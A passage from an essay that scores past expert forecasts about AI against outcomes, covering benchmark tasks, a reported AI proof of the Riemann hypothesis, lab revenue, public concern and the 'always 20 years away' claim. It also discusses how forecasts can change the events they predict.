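| Routinely produce new theorems for top mathematics journals | After 2033 | Not clearly |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | No earlier than HLMI (2047) | Yes, with one possible objection |

The first two tasks fit the forecast well. By March 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that Cotra says would take people weeks or months. Building a payment website from a clear specification is much easier. For fine-tuning, the best evidence is that models beat the human baseline on RE-Bench, which includes a fine-tuning exercise. However, RE-Bench supplies starting code, whereas the ESPAI task allows only a one-sentence description. Since the forecast gave both tasks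 at least a 50% chance "by 2028", success in 2025 or 2026 doesn't show that the forecast was too late.

The mathematical forecasts look much less accurate. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the ESPAI question gives as examples of what would count. In the combined forecast, the chance of such a success did not reach 50% until at least two decades later.

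The AI must solve the problem "without more input from humans", so the proof doesn't strictly qualify if mathematicians guided the AI along the way. But the milestone requires only that a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year, and after the proof it would be hard to argue that none could.

The same proof doesn't meet the conditions of the question about journal theorems. AI would have to prove such theorems routinely and think of them itself, whereas people had posed the Riemann hypothesis long ago. Respondents had expected AI to produce journal theorems before it solved a famous problem. They may have underestimated how much a precise question helps AI, which can then search for a proof without having to decide what is worth proving.

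The forecast for famous problems was badly wrong, but examples like the Riemann hypothesis attract attention because they happened. A fair test would score all 39 tasks, including those that AI still can't do.

Respondents' revisions suggest that some earlier forecasts were too early. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. These revisions are weaker evidence than outcomes, because the team kept old tasks on the list even if AI might already have done them, and some respondents may not have known that it had.

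### Money, public opinion and policy

AI Digest's survey included two questions about AI's place in society, and the forecasters missed both by a wide margin. The first was about the combined annualized revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Revenue is a reasonable proxy for adoption, so AI adoption seems to have been faster than these enthusiasts expected.

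The forecasts were too low mainly because revenue grew almost fivefold, while many forecasters expected it to double or triple. One other explanation Epoch AI considers is that the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The second question was what share of Americans would call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Some forecasters had expected job losses and safety fears to cause a surge of concern. This group therefore underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern. One survey can't establish a pattern, but if this one holds, people who understand the technology may predict pressure for a basic income too early, even when they predict the technology itself too late.

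Few forecasts about employment, regulation and basic income have resolved yet. Most of the surveys on surveillance and basic income look ahead to 2040 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues say that AGI forecasters lack resolved forecasts to check their calibration against, and the lack is even greater for forecasts of AGI's social effects.

The economists' forecasts of US policy can be scored at the end of December 2026. They gave a basic income less than a 1% chance, and with under four weeks left, Congress is very unlikely to enact one. If it doesn't, someone who had said 5% would also get an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. The result will be of almost no use in judging whether the United States will have a basic income in 2050.

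One of LEAP's more informative questions about the end of 2026 concerns the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who have at most a year of experience. The median expert expected it to stay near 7%, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Even if the share stays that low, that won't prove AI is the cause, since some panelists expected the wider economy to keep junior hiring low.

Social effects can be hard to measure even after they happen. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Newer tools may well give a different result. But if people can misjudge their own speed this badly, their impressions are a poor way to check whether a productivity forecast came true.

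### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

According to an old claim, experts always put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, so their dates recede as fast as time passes. ESPAI's three surveys provide the best test:

| Survey | Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Years until a 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 122 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 |

The claim fails for both questions. If experts had always placed HLMI 45 years ahead, the 2023 survey would have given 2068 instead of 2047. Between 2016 and 2022 the date hardly moved, so the wait shrank by about a year each year, as it should if experts learn nothing surprising. The date then moved sharply earlier in the 2023 survey. The FAOL date moved later and then earlier, but it was never close to 25 years away.

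Forecasts on Metaculus have moved even further. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasts shifted from about 50 years away to about five, even for definitions that require robotics.

In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median year of 2050, which was 24 years away. ESPAI's answer in 2023 was also 24 years away, but the two questions were so different that the match is mostly a coincidence and gives the claim little support.

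Experts could keep pushing back their forecast date without being foolish or inconsistent. Suppose someone thinks a necessary breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening each year, however long people have waited. The chance that it still hasn't happened after 23 years is 0.97²³, or about 50%, so this person will say "in about 23 years" every year until the breakthrough comes. The jump in 2023 also shows that experts take progress into account. Failing to do so would be a stronger reason to criticize them than a receding date.

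### From one year to 2050

The AI Futures Project notes that the accuracy of AI Digest's forecasters on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030, their median date. But people who expected it later did equally well on the same questions, so this accuracy doesn't favor 2030 over later dates.

People who expect the same very high benchmark scores can still disagree about whether a model with those scores could soon do most jobs, because some think real work requires abilities that the tests don't measure. Epoch AI describes this disagreement as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

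Results that were about equally likely under two theories do little to show which theory is right. Suppose a reader finds two theories equally plausible, one putting human-level machines around 2030 and the other around 2060. If this year's benchmark results had a 30% chance under the first theory and a 25% chance under the second, the reader should then give the first theory a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or about 55%. If the results had only a 5% chance under the second theory, that probability would be about 86%.

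A year of results can help show whose forecast for 2050 is better only if people who disagree about 2050 also disagree about next year. Adding benchmarks helps less than one might hope because the same models tend to do well on all of them, so five good forecasts may amount to little more than one good forecast of the general pace of progress.

Questions about AI's role in research would probably separate the theories better. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks, or that largely automates more than half of AI research. They say either would require people who expect slow progress to revise their assumptions. Short-term tests of forecasts about a basic income or mass surveillance would have to concern votes, budgets and court rulings. Predicting FrontierMath scores to within a percentage point does not show that a person can predict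 those events.

Short-term accuracy is still some evidence of how well someone forecasts the long term. It can show that a forecaster didn't look up the current record, confused a company's revenue with its growth, or predicted an impossible score, as some did on RE-Bench. Someone who makes such mistakes about next year will probably make them about 2050 too.

### When a forecast changes what happens

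A forecast about AI can affect whether it comes true by influencing investors, companies and governments. Sarma and colleagues write that some models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. A forecast of rapid progress can thus make that progress more likely by attracting money for the computers it requires. A forecast of disaster can make disaster less likely if it persuades governments to prevent it.

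Suppose mass unemployment by 2040 is 40% likely if a government does nothing and 10% likely if it retrains workers on a large scale, and the chance of retraining is 1.25 times the probability of unemployment that a forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 40%, retraining becomes 50% likely, and the true chance of unemployment falls to 25%. If the forecaster publishes 25% instead, retraining becomes less likely, and the true chance of unemployment rises to about 31%.

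The forecaster needs a number p that is still correct after the government has reacted to it:

p = 0.4 × (1 − 1.25p) + 0.1 × 1.25p

The solution is about 29%. In real life, nobody knows how strongly a government will react, and other forecasters are publishing their own numbers. Such effects are also hard to measure afterward, because nobody can observe the same country without the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have tended to underuse forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a bare probability whether their actions would change it. They recommend asking what would happen under different policies. In the example, the useful forecasts are the 40% and the 10%, since together they show what retraining would achieve. But the government will either retrain workers or not, so researchers will be able to score only one of the two.
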